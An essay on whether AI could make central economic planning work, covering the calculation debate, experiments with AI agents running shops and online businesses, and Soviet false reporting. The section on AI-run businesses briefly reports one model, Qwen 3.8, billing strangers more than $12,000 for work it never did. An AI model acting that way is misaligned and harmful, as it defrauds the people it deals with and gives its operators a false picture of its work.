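Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that planning inside a company is viable only while markets outside it generate prices. This is an objection to supporters of planning, who often cite Walmart as a planned economy that works. Walmart knows what a pallet of tinned tomatoes costs because suppliers compete to sell it one, and it learns it has misjudged a town when shoppers go to a competitor. A planner for the whole economy would have neither check unless it built a substitute. Shadow prices can replace suppliers' prices where the production techniques are known, but they don't show that somebody else would have run the shops better.

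The café model leaves this gap open because it takes the value of what the cafés produce as given. It also gives an odd result when applied to a whole economy. If the law forbids independent trade, a manager can realise no value without headquarters, so α is zero and any gain from coordination is enough to favour central ownership. The ban would therefore make central ownership appear efficient.

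### Knowledge that exchange creates

Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argue that faster computers would not help a central planner, because the knowledge of which projects are worth their resources is created when owners trade. Their 2023 article on "technosocialism", which Lynne Kiesling quotes at length in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, builds on Mises's argument about capital goods. Kiesling adds a distinction between economic calculation, in which people judge what they would give up by using a thing one way instead of another, and computation, which works on the data those judgements leave behind.

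Pirrong makes the same point against Sandbu in more practical terms. Sandbu's AI is supposed to learn from the prices and quantities in vast numbers of transactions, but if AI allocates resources, "those transactions will never occur".

The Cosmos Institute essay uses the Sony Walkman as an example. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, and most of the company opposed the product. Co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway in 1979. According to the essay, more data on what consumers said they wanted would not have helped, since people came to want Walkmans partly because Walkmans existed.

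This is partly persuasive, but it combines three claims: that people learn by trying, that the trial has to be a sale, and that the seller has to risk his or her own money. A planner can run trials, and it can run them as sales. It could have made 5,000 Walkmans, put them in forty shops and counted how many sold. Lange's scheme and Cottrell and Cockshott's both leave shoppers free to choose, so the transactions that Pirrong says would vanish would still take place in every shop. His objection succeeds against a planner who predicts what people want instead of letting them choose in shops, which is roughly what Sandbu proposes. A planner could even learn something about how much people value free afternoons by letting them choose their hours at a posted wage.

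Capital goods are harder to plan than consumer goods. The planner has no shop sales of blast furnaces to learn from and has to guess what conditions a new one will face. Private investors also have to guess, but several of them can back different guesses at the same time.

Someone must also decide which trials to run. The Walkman example does not clearly favor the market on this point, because Morita overruled his colleagues from the top of a large company, and the head of a planning agency could do the same. In a market, however, another firm could have tried the idea if Sony had rejected it. A planning authority's refusal is final unless it sets money aside for proposals it thinks are bad. Gmeiner and Harper consider leaving small businesses outside the plan, much as China let firms sell freely once they had met the state's goals. They worry that a successful firm would come under the plan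 as it grew. The government could promise to leave it alone, but each such promise would reduce the share of the economy that it plans centrally.

Requiring people to risk their own money on a trial mainly affects their incentives, because a failed product yields the same information whoever paid for it. But people who stand to lose money may choose more carefully and give up sooner. Gmeiner and Harper cite estimates that about 40 per cent of new consumer products fail, and only half of the American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. They think markets outperformed central planning because losses close failed ventures quickly, and a planner would need an equally dependable way to stop its own failed ventures.

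In *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood defend planning against Boettke and Candela and argue that technological advances affect its feasibility. They seem right on this narrow point. Even if knowledge comes only from trials, cheap computing lets a planner run more of them and revise the plan more often.

Gmeiner and Harper, who reject planning, concede that AI seriously undermines the arguments of Hayek and Mises. They think the remaining problem is choosing goals. They imagine a drug costing hundreds of thousands of dollars that would give a dying patient two or three more months. A planner trying to preserve life would buy it, whereas one trying to get the most health from each dollar would treat somebody else. Sensors cannot determine which goal to choose. Markets allocate treatment by willingness to pay, but a planner has to write down a rule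 in advance.

### AI agents running businesses

If a planner has to choose trials, it needs something like an entrepreneur's judgement. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI has such judgement by giving it businesses to run.

AI does well in simulation. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ends with an average of $15,515. However, a program generates the customers' purchases from price, weather, season and other factors, so the model only has to cope with behaviour that someone has already programmed.

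Real customers have been more difficult. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) began with a version of its Claude model running a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. By December 2025 newer models and better tools had largely eliminated loss-making weeks, and the shop had branches in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI, acting as chief executive, cut discounts by about 80 per cent but tripled refunds. Both AIs were willing to agree a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law forbids such contracts.

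Andon Labs then tried a café in Stockholm, with human baristas and an agent based on Google's Gemini as manager. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within a month of opening in mid-April the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. The agent arranged permits and hired staff competently, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited working memory, which no longer held its earlier orders. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the AI manager of the company's San Francisco store dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy it had written itself. These failures differ from the one Hayek described, in which the centre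 could not obtain the facts, because the agent had obtained them and lost track of them.

Other failures came from pursuing a target. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) described an experiment that gave each of seven leading models $300 and a computer, with instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. One, Qwen 3.8, had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it never did.

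In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each invented and ran five online businesses. Each business started with $1,000, opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours without human help, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). All fifteen lost money, for a total loss of $2,742 before computing costs.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
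|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending almost nothing. Most human founders would also be losing money after three days, so the share of advertisement clicks that lead to purchases is a better comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 achieved 1.7 per cent, while about 4 per cent is typical for businesses run by people.

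Still, the sales count against the strongest version of the claim about exchange. Claude Fable 5.2 guessed that strangers would pay for same-day funeral programmes and for energy-code reports that builders need for permits, and some did. It learned something about demand by offering goods for sale, even though it had no money of its own at risk. But the funeral business lost $503, more than any of the other fourteen businesses, so the discovery was not yet worth its cost.

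All these agents bought supplies at market prices and sold to customers who could refuse. If they become profitable, AI will have replaced the shopkeeper and left the market in place. AI can also support exchange directly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents haggled over people's belongings for them and closed deals without asking first. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this in their model, since data can travel in both directions between the cafés and headquarters.

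### The choice to centralise

Better information would not make a planner benevolent. Acemoglu's example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He thinks Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so the famine was not a miscalculation. Acemoglu sees a milder version of the danger in market economies, where a few companies build the leading models and much of humanity may get its information from one of them. The harm from centralisation depends on who is in control, and he wants regulation to encourage decentralisation, which makes the degree of centralisation partly a political choice. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that efficiency alone does not determine how centralised decisions are. Merger control, privacy law and professional licensing can keep decisions local even where a central computer would make them more cheaply.

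## How much a planner must know about individuals

The second premise of the reply to planning is that a planner can get its facts only by watching people. Robson and Tosi defend an extreme version of this premise. They argue that everyone's desires, beliefs and needs affect supply and demand and keep changing, so a planning AI would have to track or model the relevant thoughts of everyone in the global economy in real time, which they consider impossible. If they are right, even total surveillance would be insufficient, because cameras and purchase records do not capture thoughts.

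They anticipate the objection that a planner could rely on general facts about human nature, such as everyone's need for water. They reply that nobody can say what water is worth without knowing how people value the alternatives. They also expect AI to make the planner's task harder, because once AI systems buy and sell for themselves, the planner must predict those systems too, including their predictions of one another.

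They are right about water, but their conclusion doesn't follow, because markets don't track thoughts either. A shopkeeper who sells a bottle of water learns that someone paid a euro for it, but not whether the buyer was thirsty, and the price of water adjusts without that information. The buyer's decision already reflects the trade-off with everything else she could have bought. A planner who leaves people free to choose in shops sees the same decisions. The planner can likewise record an order from a purchasing program without knowing the reasoning that produced it.

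Like Pirrong's objection to Sandbu, the argument does succeed against a planner that predicts people's choices instead of letting them choose. How much a planner must know about people therefore depends on which decisions it takes away from them.

### Three versions of Max

In *Max*, Parson (2020) imagines an AI, Max, that runs an economy with unlimited free computing power. Parson does not assume that data is also unlimited and free, and calls it "the weakest and most troublesome link in the chain". Goods are still scarce, firms still exist, and people still decide what to consume. Parson keeps consumer choice partly for the sake of liberty and partly because Max may have no other way to learn what people want.

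Quantity Max is a quantity planner, like Gosplan. It needs to know every firm's stocks, capacity and methods, as well as what consumers want. Parson thinks firms already hold most of the production data in their sensors, machine logs and accounts, since companies such as Amazon use these to plan huge operations. But these data also include complete records of workers' training, skills and behaviour, which are data about people. The thought experiment drops Quantity Max for another reason. Managers with private information can cut quality or skim off inputs, and Max would have to stop them. More detailed orders would reduce this problem but not remove it.

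Price Max sets the price of every good, including what firms sell to one another. To get the prices right, it must discover or estimate everything a market would have revealed: what resources exist, what else they could be used for, which techniques are available and what consumers prefer. It also has to suppress black markets. Suppose a baker would sell a loaf for €2, but Max sets the price at €2.30 to cover the harm done by smoke from the oven. The baker and a shopper both gain from a secret sale at €2.15. The further Max's prices are from those people would agree on themselves, the more such sales there will be, and each one removes a purchase from the figures Max relies on.

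The third version, Pigovian Max, corrects prices. It is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm bystanders. Max announces each tax or subsidy before the buyer and seller commit to a sale, and it does not need to know most of what they know about ovens and appetites. It mainly needs scientific evidence about the smoke and an estimate of how much people value clean air. Like any tax authority, it would also have to suppress unrecorded sales.

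Two complications reduce this advantage. Max still has to examine the details of a deal when one side knows much more than the other, as in the sale of a used car. People who know a correction is coming might also manipulate the price they first agree on, and Max could catch this only by making some of the same estimates as Price Max.

None of these versions requires Max to know who bought the loaf. Max would need to know that if it set a separate price or correction for each combination of buyer, seller and item. The harm done by baking a loaf hardly depends on who eats it, so Max would lose little by treating all similar loaves alike. Individual pricing is useful mainly for redistribution. Max would know the most each buyer would pay and the least each seller would accept. It could charge poor buyers less and pay poor sellers more, or tax part of the gain from every deal without deterring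 anyone from trading.

People would lose the anonymity of buying and selling. Parson compares Max to an all-knowing god from whom people can hide almost nothing, though Max might keep their records private from others. It would also be tempting to widen the definition of harm. Max might begin by taxing firms whose managers make workers miserable, and no technical barrier would then stop it from taxing people for secret vices or unpopular religious beliefs.

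Max therefore requires population surveillance only if it redistributes through individual prices. A government can redistribute through income tax instead, which requires a record of each person's income but not of the bread they buy. Parson suspects that privacy would disappear under Max anyway, but gives no argument that balancing supply and demand requires this. Max might protect consumer data better than Google or Amazon does, for example by forbidding its reuse. But strict privacy rules might hamper Max more than they hamper companies, which learn about their customers by dealing with them.

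### The least that people must communicate

Economists have worked out how much information any method of allocation requires, whether or not it uses markets. In the 1970s Leonid Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, turned Hayek's remarks about prices into mathematics. They showed that when goods are divisible and people prefer mixtures to extremes, no method in a broad class can confirm that an allocation is efficient with fewer numbers than announcing market prices does. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, extended the idea to goods that come in whole units and to methods of every kind. They proved that any exchange of messages that finds an efficient allocation must also reveal prices that support it, meaning prices at which everybody would choose what the allocation gives them.

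*Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal, 2006) gives an example in which one object, say a bicycle, should go to whichever of two people values it more. Anna and Ben each value it at €0, €1, €2 or €3, and each knows only their own figure. Announcing both figures takes four bits (yes-or-no signals), two from each person, but two bits in total are enough. Anna says "low" if her figure is 0 or 1 and "high" if it is 2 or 3. Ben then says who gets the bicycle. If Anna said "low", he takes it unless his figure is 0. If she said "high", he takes it only if his figure is 3.

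Suppose Anna says "low" and Ben takes the bicycle. Her figure must be at most €1 and his must be at least €1. At a price of €1, he is content to buy and she is content to go without, so €1 is a supporting price. Anyone who heard the conversation could work out this price, even though neither of them mentioned a price or disclosed an exact figure.

This result does not depend on the method. What each person says depends only on their own figure, so when the conversation ends, any figure still possible for Anna could occur with any figure still possible for Ben. They can be sure that Ben should get the bicycle only if his lowest possible figure is at least as high as Anna's highest. Any number from her highest to his lowest is then a supporting price. The proof for a whole economy uses the same reasoning, with a set of prices in place of a single number.

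The theorem assumes that everyone tells the truth and concerns only how much information must be communicated. That amount can be enormous for markets as well as planners. With 30 items that people may value in combination, there are more than a billion possible bundles. In the worst case, the messages must reveal a price for every bundle, which takes as much communication as a full account of one person's preferences. Even a rough solution may be out of reach, since guaranteeing a better result than selling all the items as one lot takes communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

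But easier cases are common. If items are substitutes in a suitable sense, one price per item is enough, and people can find those prices with a manageable number of messages. Nisan and Segal show that when the items are identical, a nearly efficient allocation needs far less communication than a perfectly efficient one.

The theorem therefore supports the first premise, since a planner who wants an efficient result must somehow obtain the information that prices carry. It does not support the second. It counts messages, and a message can be as thin as "I would buy one at that price". People can send such messages by buying things, and the planner needs no camera, name or purchase history to receive them. In the hard cases the supporting prices may have to differ from person to person, so the planner must at least know which answers came from the same participant. A numbered account would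 be enough. (One of the theorem's conditions is called "privacy preservation", but it means only that people don't know one another's preferences at the start. It places no limit on what they go on to reveal.)

A planner does not always need the minimum information, which applies to results that are certain to be efficient. Suppose, to adapt another of Segal's examples, that a town of 10,000 people could build a footbridge for €3,000. Each resident has a 60 per cent chance of gaining €1 from it and otherwise gains nothing. The total benefit will almost certainly be close to €6,000, so the town can build the bridge without asking anybody. To prove that the bridge is worthwhile, the town would have to find 3,000 residents who would each pay €1. For public goods of this kind, a planner can do well with a reasonable estimate and no personal data.

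### Factory data in Chile

Chile's Project Cybersyn was an attempt to manage industry with very little information about people. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* recounts that by the end of 1971, Salvador Allende's government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, and needed a way to run them. Stafford Beer's design relied on telex machines, which transmit typed messages, because the state telecommunications company had 400 unused in storage. They would connect the factories to the only mainframe computer the national computer centre could spare.

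Factories would send in a few production figures, ideally every day. Chilean engineers had to study each enterprise to decide which indicators to follow and what range was normal for each. When a figure looked unusual, the software estimated whether it was a passing anomaly, a lasting jump or the start of a trend. Officials could then attend to the factories in trouble instead of reading long monthly or yearly reports on all of them. Beer wanted workers to design the models of their own factories because they knew the plants best. The system used people's knowledge of production but did not need records about them as individuals.

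In October 1972, thousands of truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. The government used the network's telex machines to learn which roads were open, keep track of its trucks, and direct fuel and raw materials to the places that most needed them. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Medina concludes that it helped the government survive.

In *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, Edwards tries to measure the network's effect. The strike reduced industrial output by roughly 9 per cent. Using monthly data for twenty sectors, Edwards estimated how much output each should have lost to the transport shortage. The government's four priority sectors beat their predictions by an average of 17 index points. However, if the priority label were reassigned at random, the gap between priority and other sectors would be at least as large as the observed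 one about one time in ten. Priority sectors presumably also got trucks and fuel first, whatever system carried the orders. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the network helped.

The strike also tested only the simplest part of Cybersyn, in which people typed messages to one another. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina 2011) explains that Chile never completed the full system. Fernando Flores, the official who had invited Beer, came to think that even a finished version could not deal with inflation, the lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices or black-market hoarding. Hoarding matters most here because a mill's daily output figures do not show who is piling up flour at home. In December 1972 Beer proposed extending the system to distribution and consumption, but the coup came nine months later. Cybersyn is therefore some evidence that planners can coordinate factories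 and transport in an emergency without watching the population, but it does not show how they would learn what people want.

### Sales totals and labour tokens

Cottrell and Cockshott propose that planners use shop sales to learn what people want. People would earn labour tokens by working and spend them in shops. Suppose a loaf takes 6 minutes of work to make, counting the work that went into the flour and the oven, and a pie takes 20 minutes. The planning authority first charges those amounts. Bread sells out by noon, so the authority raises its price to 8 minutes, at which the supply lasts all day. Pies go unsold, so it cuts their price to 15 minutes. Bread now sells for a third more than the labour it contains and pies for a quarter less, so the next plan moves workers and ovens from pies to bread.

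For each product, the authority uses the number sold, the price and the labour content. Sales totals are enough for this rule to work, so the scheme is a counterexample to the claim that only someone who watches individuals can know what people want.

The scheme does create some personal records, though. Somebody has to count each worker's hours to issue the tokens, as any payroll office does. Paper tokens leave no record of purchases, but a token account linked to a name would record every one. The authority could delete those purchase records, or never create them, without losing anything it needs for the plan.

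Sales totals also don't show how many people went home without bread after it sold out, though time-stamped sales and small changes in price would help planners estimate this. Nor do totals show whether sales fell because tastes changed or because the bread got worse. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, points out that a factory told to make 100 loaves has every incentive to cut corners, and that planners tend to respond with ever more detailed rules. Planners could check quality by inspecting the bread, whereas identifying the customers would not help much.

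Planners can also use regularities across groups. Samothrakis mentions that demand for different shoe sizes follows from the ages of the population. A planner with census totals can therefore order children's shoes in roughly the right sizes without measuring anybody's feet. This works less well for unusual tastes, where the planner has to rely on special orders. A customer who asks for a left-handed guitar reveals a fact about herself, but only once, by choice, and to get the guitar.

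### Food rations in Jharkhand

A planner needs personal data to allocate goods by need. It cannot give extra food to poor households, for example, without some way of telling which households are poor. India's Public Distribution System has long sold subsidised grain to families who hold ration cards, but some of the grain never reaches them. To reduce this leakage, the state of Jharkhand began to require a biometric check against Aadhaar, the national identity system, when a household collected its ration.

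*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) evaluated the change with a randomised trial in an area with about 15 million beneficiaries. The check alone did not reduce leakage, but it cut by about 10 per cent the value of the rations received by people who had not already registered an Aadhaar number. Leakage fell later, when the government began using records of verified sales to decide how much grain each shop should get, but genuine recipients also lost some of their food as a result. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point during the period.

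At the same time, the government was cancelling ration cards that it said belonged to "ghost beneficiaries" who did not exist. According to The Wire, a sample survey by the same researchers found that close to 88 per cent of the cancelled cards belonged to real households.

Critics of the biometric checks think they targeted the wrong problem. Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* argues that identity fraud was never a serious cause of leakage. A shopkeeper who hands over four kilos of rice and records five is cheating a real customer, so a successful fingerprint scan does not stop him. Another study by the critics had concluded that the checks brought "pain without gain", and that widows, the elderly and manual workers were among the worst affected. The two groups agree that the check itself achieved little and excluded people, but they disagree over whether the later fall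 in leakage justifies keeping it. Drawing on over a decade of research, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend offline alternatives for people the system fails to recognise. They also want governments to use biometric checks to make things easier for recipients, rather than mainly to save money.

India is not a planned economy, and any country that gives benefits to particular groups has to identify them, so the trial is evidence about allocation by need under any economic system. It also tested a fairly modest form of data collection, since the government checked identity only at the moment of purchase and did not monitor people continuously. Even with precise data on identity, the government did not know who was really getting the grain, and its mistakes left people without food. The same mistakes would be far more dangerous if a planner controlled all the rice, because a family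 in Jharkhand without a valid card could still try to buy rice at the market price.

A planner who wants to avoid this can subsidise basic food for everyone. Shops then don't need to identify anyone, although the authority also subsidises rice that richer households would have bought anyway. Medical care is harder to provide without identifying people. Only some people need insulin, so a doctor has to know who is diabetic, but the insulin factory needs only the total number of doses.

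### Totals without records

A cryptographic technique called secure multiparty computation can produce such totals without giving anyone access to the individual entries. Suppose two farmers want to sell 40 and 25 tonnes of beet, and three computers must find the total without receiving either figure. The first farmer splits 40 into three random-looking numbers that add up to it on a clock with 100 hours, such as 73, 12 and 55. (They add up to 140, which is 40 after one full turn.) The second farmer splits 25 into 8, 90 and 27. Each computer receives only one random-looking number from each farmer and adds the two on the same clock, giving 81, 2 and 82. Those three results add up to 165, which is 65 on the clock, the correct total.

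Danish farmers used a more elaborate version in January 2008, which Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues believe was the first large-scale practical application of the technique (*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*). Several thousand farmers held contracts to deliver sugar beet to Danisco, the country's only processor. The European Union had cut its support for the crop, so the contracts needed to move to the farms where beet still paid best. An auction could do this, but bids reveal a lot about a farmer's productivity and finances, which Danisco could have used in its next contract negotiation. About 80 per cent of the farmers who answered a survey agreed it was important to keep their bids confidential.

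Danisco, the growers' association and a research project therefore ran the auction jointly, with one computer each. Every bidder stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. Software on the bidder's own machine split and encrypted these figures before sending them. The three computers calculated total supply and demand in encrypted form, then compared the two at a price in the middle of the range. If demand was higher, they moved to the upper half of the range, and otherwise to the lower half. They needed about twelve comparisons to find the price at which supply met demand. The auction had 1,229 bidders and transferred about 25,000 tonnes of production rights.

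This is the task that Lange gave his Central Planning Board, carried out for one product. Each farmer's bid listed thousands of quantities, far more than the minimum communication identified by the theorem about prices, yet almost all of it stayed secret. How much people communicate does not determine how much an authority learns about them. Segal makes the related point that with a perfectly trustworthy mediator, people would learn nothing about one another beyond the outcome. Secure computation replaces that mediator with several parties who need not trust one another completely.

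A published total can still reveal information about one person. If a village pharmacy reports 41 patients on a certain drug one week and 42 the week after a new family arrives, neighbours can guess that someone in the family takes it. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, adds random noise to each total before publication. The noise is large enough that including or leaving out one person changes the probability of any published result by at most a chosen factor. With a factor of about 1.1, and each person counted at most once, the noise typically shifts a total by around ten. That hardly matters for a plan for 10,000 loaves, but it would make a figure for a drug that three people take useless. The protection also weakens as more totals about the same people are published. After a hundred, the worst-case factor exceeds 20,000, which is effectively no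 guarantee. A planner who wants daily figures for every product and village would have to accept much more noise or much less privacy.

Secure computation has limits of its own. In the Danish scheme, any two of the three computers could have reconstructed the bids, so secrecy depended on Danisco and the growers having opposing interests. Three ministries of the same government would offer much less protection. The auction also had to reveal how much each farmer would trade at the final price, because somebody had to transfer the contracts. If a system calculated each family's ration in secret, the shopkeeper would still need to know how much rice to hand over, and could guess from a large discount that the customer was poor. Planning would also require more computing power. Adding protected numbers takes little computation, and the auction needed only a dozen comparisons, but choosing among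 production methods for a whole economy would need vastly more.

These methods also do not restrain a government that prefers to have the records. They show that a planner can do without most personal data, but it may have a strong reason to collect the data anyway, because encryption hides false figures as well as true ones. Bogetoft and colleagues did not build in protection against bidders who tampered with the software, since farmers had a clear interest in an auction that worked. A factory manager whose bonus depends on an easy target has no such interest in an accurate plan.

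## False reporting in planned economies

A planner can work from anonymous totals, but only if they are accurate. The argument's third premise, about misreporting and evasion, therefore matters for any plan that relies on producers' reports about themselves, even if the planner records very little about consumers.

Managers have reasons to lie in both directions. A manager may understate what the factory can produce in order to get an easy target, and after a bad year the same manager may report goods the factory never made. A planner therefore can't correct the figures by assuming that everybody exaggerates by a tenth.

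### How far one false figure travels

In the two-good economy that illustrated Leontief's equation, a tonne of coal takes 0.30 tonnes of steel to produce. If the mines tell the planner that it takes 0.36 tonnes, a fifth more, the planner will solve the equation with a false figure and get a different plan.

| Tonnes | True figure (0.30) | Padded figure (0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned steel output | 105 | 112.5 |
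| Planned coal output | 80 | 83.3 |
| Steel sent to the mines | 24 | 30 |
| Steel the mines really need | 24 | 25 |

The mines gain 5 tonnes of spare steel. To provide it, the mills have to make 7.5 more tonnes of steel and the mines have to dig 3.3 more tonnes of coal, while final users receive the same amounts as they would have anyway. Both material balances still agree, so checking the arithmetic would not expose the lie. If the mines hide or waste the spare steel, next year's records will show 30 tonnes of steel going in and 83.3 tonnes of coal coming out, which will seem to confirm the false recipe.

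Padding compounds when every industry does it. If both industries overstated every input by a fifth, the planner would order about 128 tonnes of steel and 104 of coal to deliver the same 60 and 30 tonnes to final users. A planner who suspects this might cut every request by a sixth, but then a manager who told the truth would get too little and learn to pad the next request.

Soviet managers wanted spare inputs mainly as insurance. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, describes hidden stocks of materials, equipment and even labour as their first protection against late deliveries and sudden increases in their targets. Managers kept these stocks secret because planners would otherwise have put them to use. Firms in a market also keep spare stock, but they pay for it out of their own revenue.

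### The ratchet effect

Planners usually base next year's target partly on this year's output. Good results therefore bring harder targets, and managers respond by holding output back. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose a mine's manager earns a bonus of €60 for each tonne above the target, and the planner adds half of any excess to the next target. One extra tonne this year earns the manager €60, but it raises next year's target by half a tonne, the following year's by a quarter, and so on, as the target drifts back towards the mine's usual output. If the manager discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, the bonuses lost to these higher targets are worth about €27, €12, €6 and so on, or €50 in total, so the manager gains only €10 from the extra tonne.

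*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) gives the general rule. If the official bonus is b per unit, the effective bonus is b/(1 + λ/r), where λ is the share of overfulfilment that the planner adds to the next target and r is the manager's discount rate. With λ at 0.5 and r at 0.1, the effective bonus is a sixth of b. A manager who expects to move on soon cares less about future targets, so r is higher, and with r at 1 the effective bonus rises to two thirds of b. Rotating managers would therefore weaken the ratchet, but it would also help those who hope to leave before anyone discovers a fraud.

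Even Soviet managers who lied about output seem to have feared the ratchet, since a false claim of 120 per cent of the plan would have raised their next target just as a true one would. Harrison found 16 cases of fraud in which the records give the output that managers claimed. The lowest claim was 100 per cent of the plan and the median was 100.9 per cent, although exceeding the plan brought generous rewards.

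A planner can try to pay for accurate promises instead. Suppose a mine can dig 100 tonnes and only its manager knows this. The planner pays the manager €3 for each tonne promised and €2 for each tonne above the promise, and deducts €4 for each tonne below it. If the mine digs 100 tonnes, the manager earns €290 after promising either 90 or 110 tonnes, and €300 after honestly promising 100. The Soviet government introduced similar bonuses in the 1970s.

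Such a bonus rewards honesty only if the manager can ignore how this year's promise will affect next year's terms. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) see a reason to use incentive schemes instead of fixing output directly, because a firm usually knows better than the planner what it can produce. But they suggest that how the schemes work depends crucially on what happens over time. If an honest promise of 100 tonnes leads the planner to offer worse terms next year, the manager has a reason to promise 90 again. The planner could commit to leaving the terms alone, but could not then use what it had learned.

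Private employers face the same problem when they raise quotas for their best workers. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments in which ratchet effects were substantial without competition in the labour market and almost absent with it, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. Competition presumably helps because a worker whose employer raises the quota unfairly can go elsewhere. A planned economy could imitate this by letting enterprises compete for managers, but the planner would have to give up control over the terms they offer.

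### Soft budget constraints

The Hungarian economist János Kornai explained in *Economics of Shortage* (1980) why extra inputs cost a socialist enterprise so little. A household that overspends eventually has to cut back, but an enterprise that overspent could expect its ministry to cover the loss with a subsidy, a tax concession, an easy loan or a higher official price. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expected a rescue had little reason to turn down expensive steel, so their demand for inputs had almost no limit. The resulting shortages gave every manager a further reason to hoard.

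Each rescue may be sensible when it happens. Suppose a ministry has spent €100 million on a mill that needs another €30 million and will be worth €50 million when finished. The first €100 million cannot be recovered, so finishing the mill gains €20 million. Managers who foresee this can understate the cost at the start and reveal the true cost later.

Better information would let the ministry reject more bad projects before they began. It would not stop later rescues, because the ministry would finish the half-built mill even with complete information. A government could program an AI planner to refuse, but ministers who could change the program would face the same choice. Market economies rescue some large banks and manufacturers for similar reasons, but Kornai argued that under socialism nearly every enterprise could expect such help.

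### Fraud in Soviet enterprises

Joseph Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). Harrison uses figures from the book to show how tempting false reporting was. A factory director who missed a month's target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200 per cent. Berliner's interviewees said that managers often "borrowed" output from the next month to meet the current month's target. They said that people rarely risked inventing a figure outright, which was a serious crime.

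After the Soviet archives opened, Harrison could compare such memories with official records. He studied 59 trials from a crackdown in 1946 and 1947, and 88 Communist Party investigations that found fraud between 1943 and 1962. The average fraud covered 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party investigations. These frauds lasted seven to eight months on average.

These averages come from the 10 trials and 29 investigations for which the records give a percentage, and officials probably chose to pursue the more serious cases. Harrison thinks undetected petty frauds outnumbered the reported cases at least a hundredfold, a guess based partly on surveys of misconduct among scientists. The records show that large frauds happened, but not how common they were.

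A supplier who lied about output usually needed help, because the customer would notice that the goods were missing. In August 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its monthly target, although it did not finish the work until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44 per cent of that month's target to produce. The provincial party secretary told the director to catch up quietly, and in early October the factory reported that it had met 100.3 per cent of the target. The false reports probably came to light because the factory won third prize in a national competition and its workers complained that they hadn't earned it.

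Farm frauds could be more elaborate. In November 1960 officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms would supposedly store until spring. The state procurement office paid the farms 680,000 rubles. In the spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms "bought them back" at the retail price for 1.4 million rubles. On paper, the farms had met their delivery target and the procurement office had made a purchase and a profitable sale. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, and workers in eastern Ukraine did not get the potatoes.

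Other managers delivered real goods of little use. In Cheliabinsk in 1960, city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as complete even though the buildings lacked floors, plastering, water or heating, and some had no roofs.

Harrison found three waves of fraud between 1943 and 1962. In each wave, cases became larger and more frequent with no obvious economic trigger, and he suspects that managers were copying one another. The last wave included the Riazan affair. In 1958 Nikita Khrushchev began a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which required deliveries to rise from 8 million to more than 20 million tons. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in Riazan province, promised huge increases, and other regions followed. They slaughtered breeding stock and horses, and counted the same meat several times as it passed between provinces. The scheme collapsed, and Larionov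 shot himself.

Harrison argues that lying was not the worst possible outcome. Riazan could have met more of its target honestly by slaughtering even more animals, but this would have left consumers worse off later. False reports can protect people from an impossible plan, so an inspector who stopped the fraud without lowering the target might have done harm.

The best-known later case was the Uzbek cotton affair. Moscow kept demanding more cotton from Uzbekistan, and from the 1970s officials there reported large quantities that nobody had picked. The central government paid for this cotton, and some of the money went on bribes to people who would otherwise have reported it missing. Soviet investigators exposed the scheme in the 1980s. Much of what people know about its size comes from those investigators, whose own methods became a political scandal.

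Some Soviet statistics are still useful despite such frauds. In the 1950s the economist Alec Nove proposed a "law of equal cheating": if managers exaggerate by about the same amount every year, reported output is too high but its growth rate is roughly right. Harrison's waves contradict this for particular years, though he thinks fraud is unlikely to have distorted the figures for long-run growth much. But a planner has to allocate this year's steel and potatoes, so an error in a single year matters a great deal.

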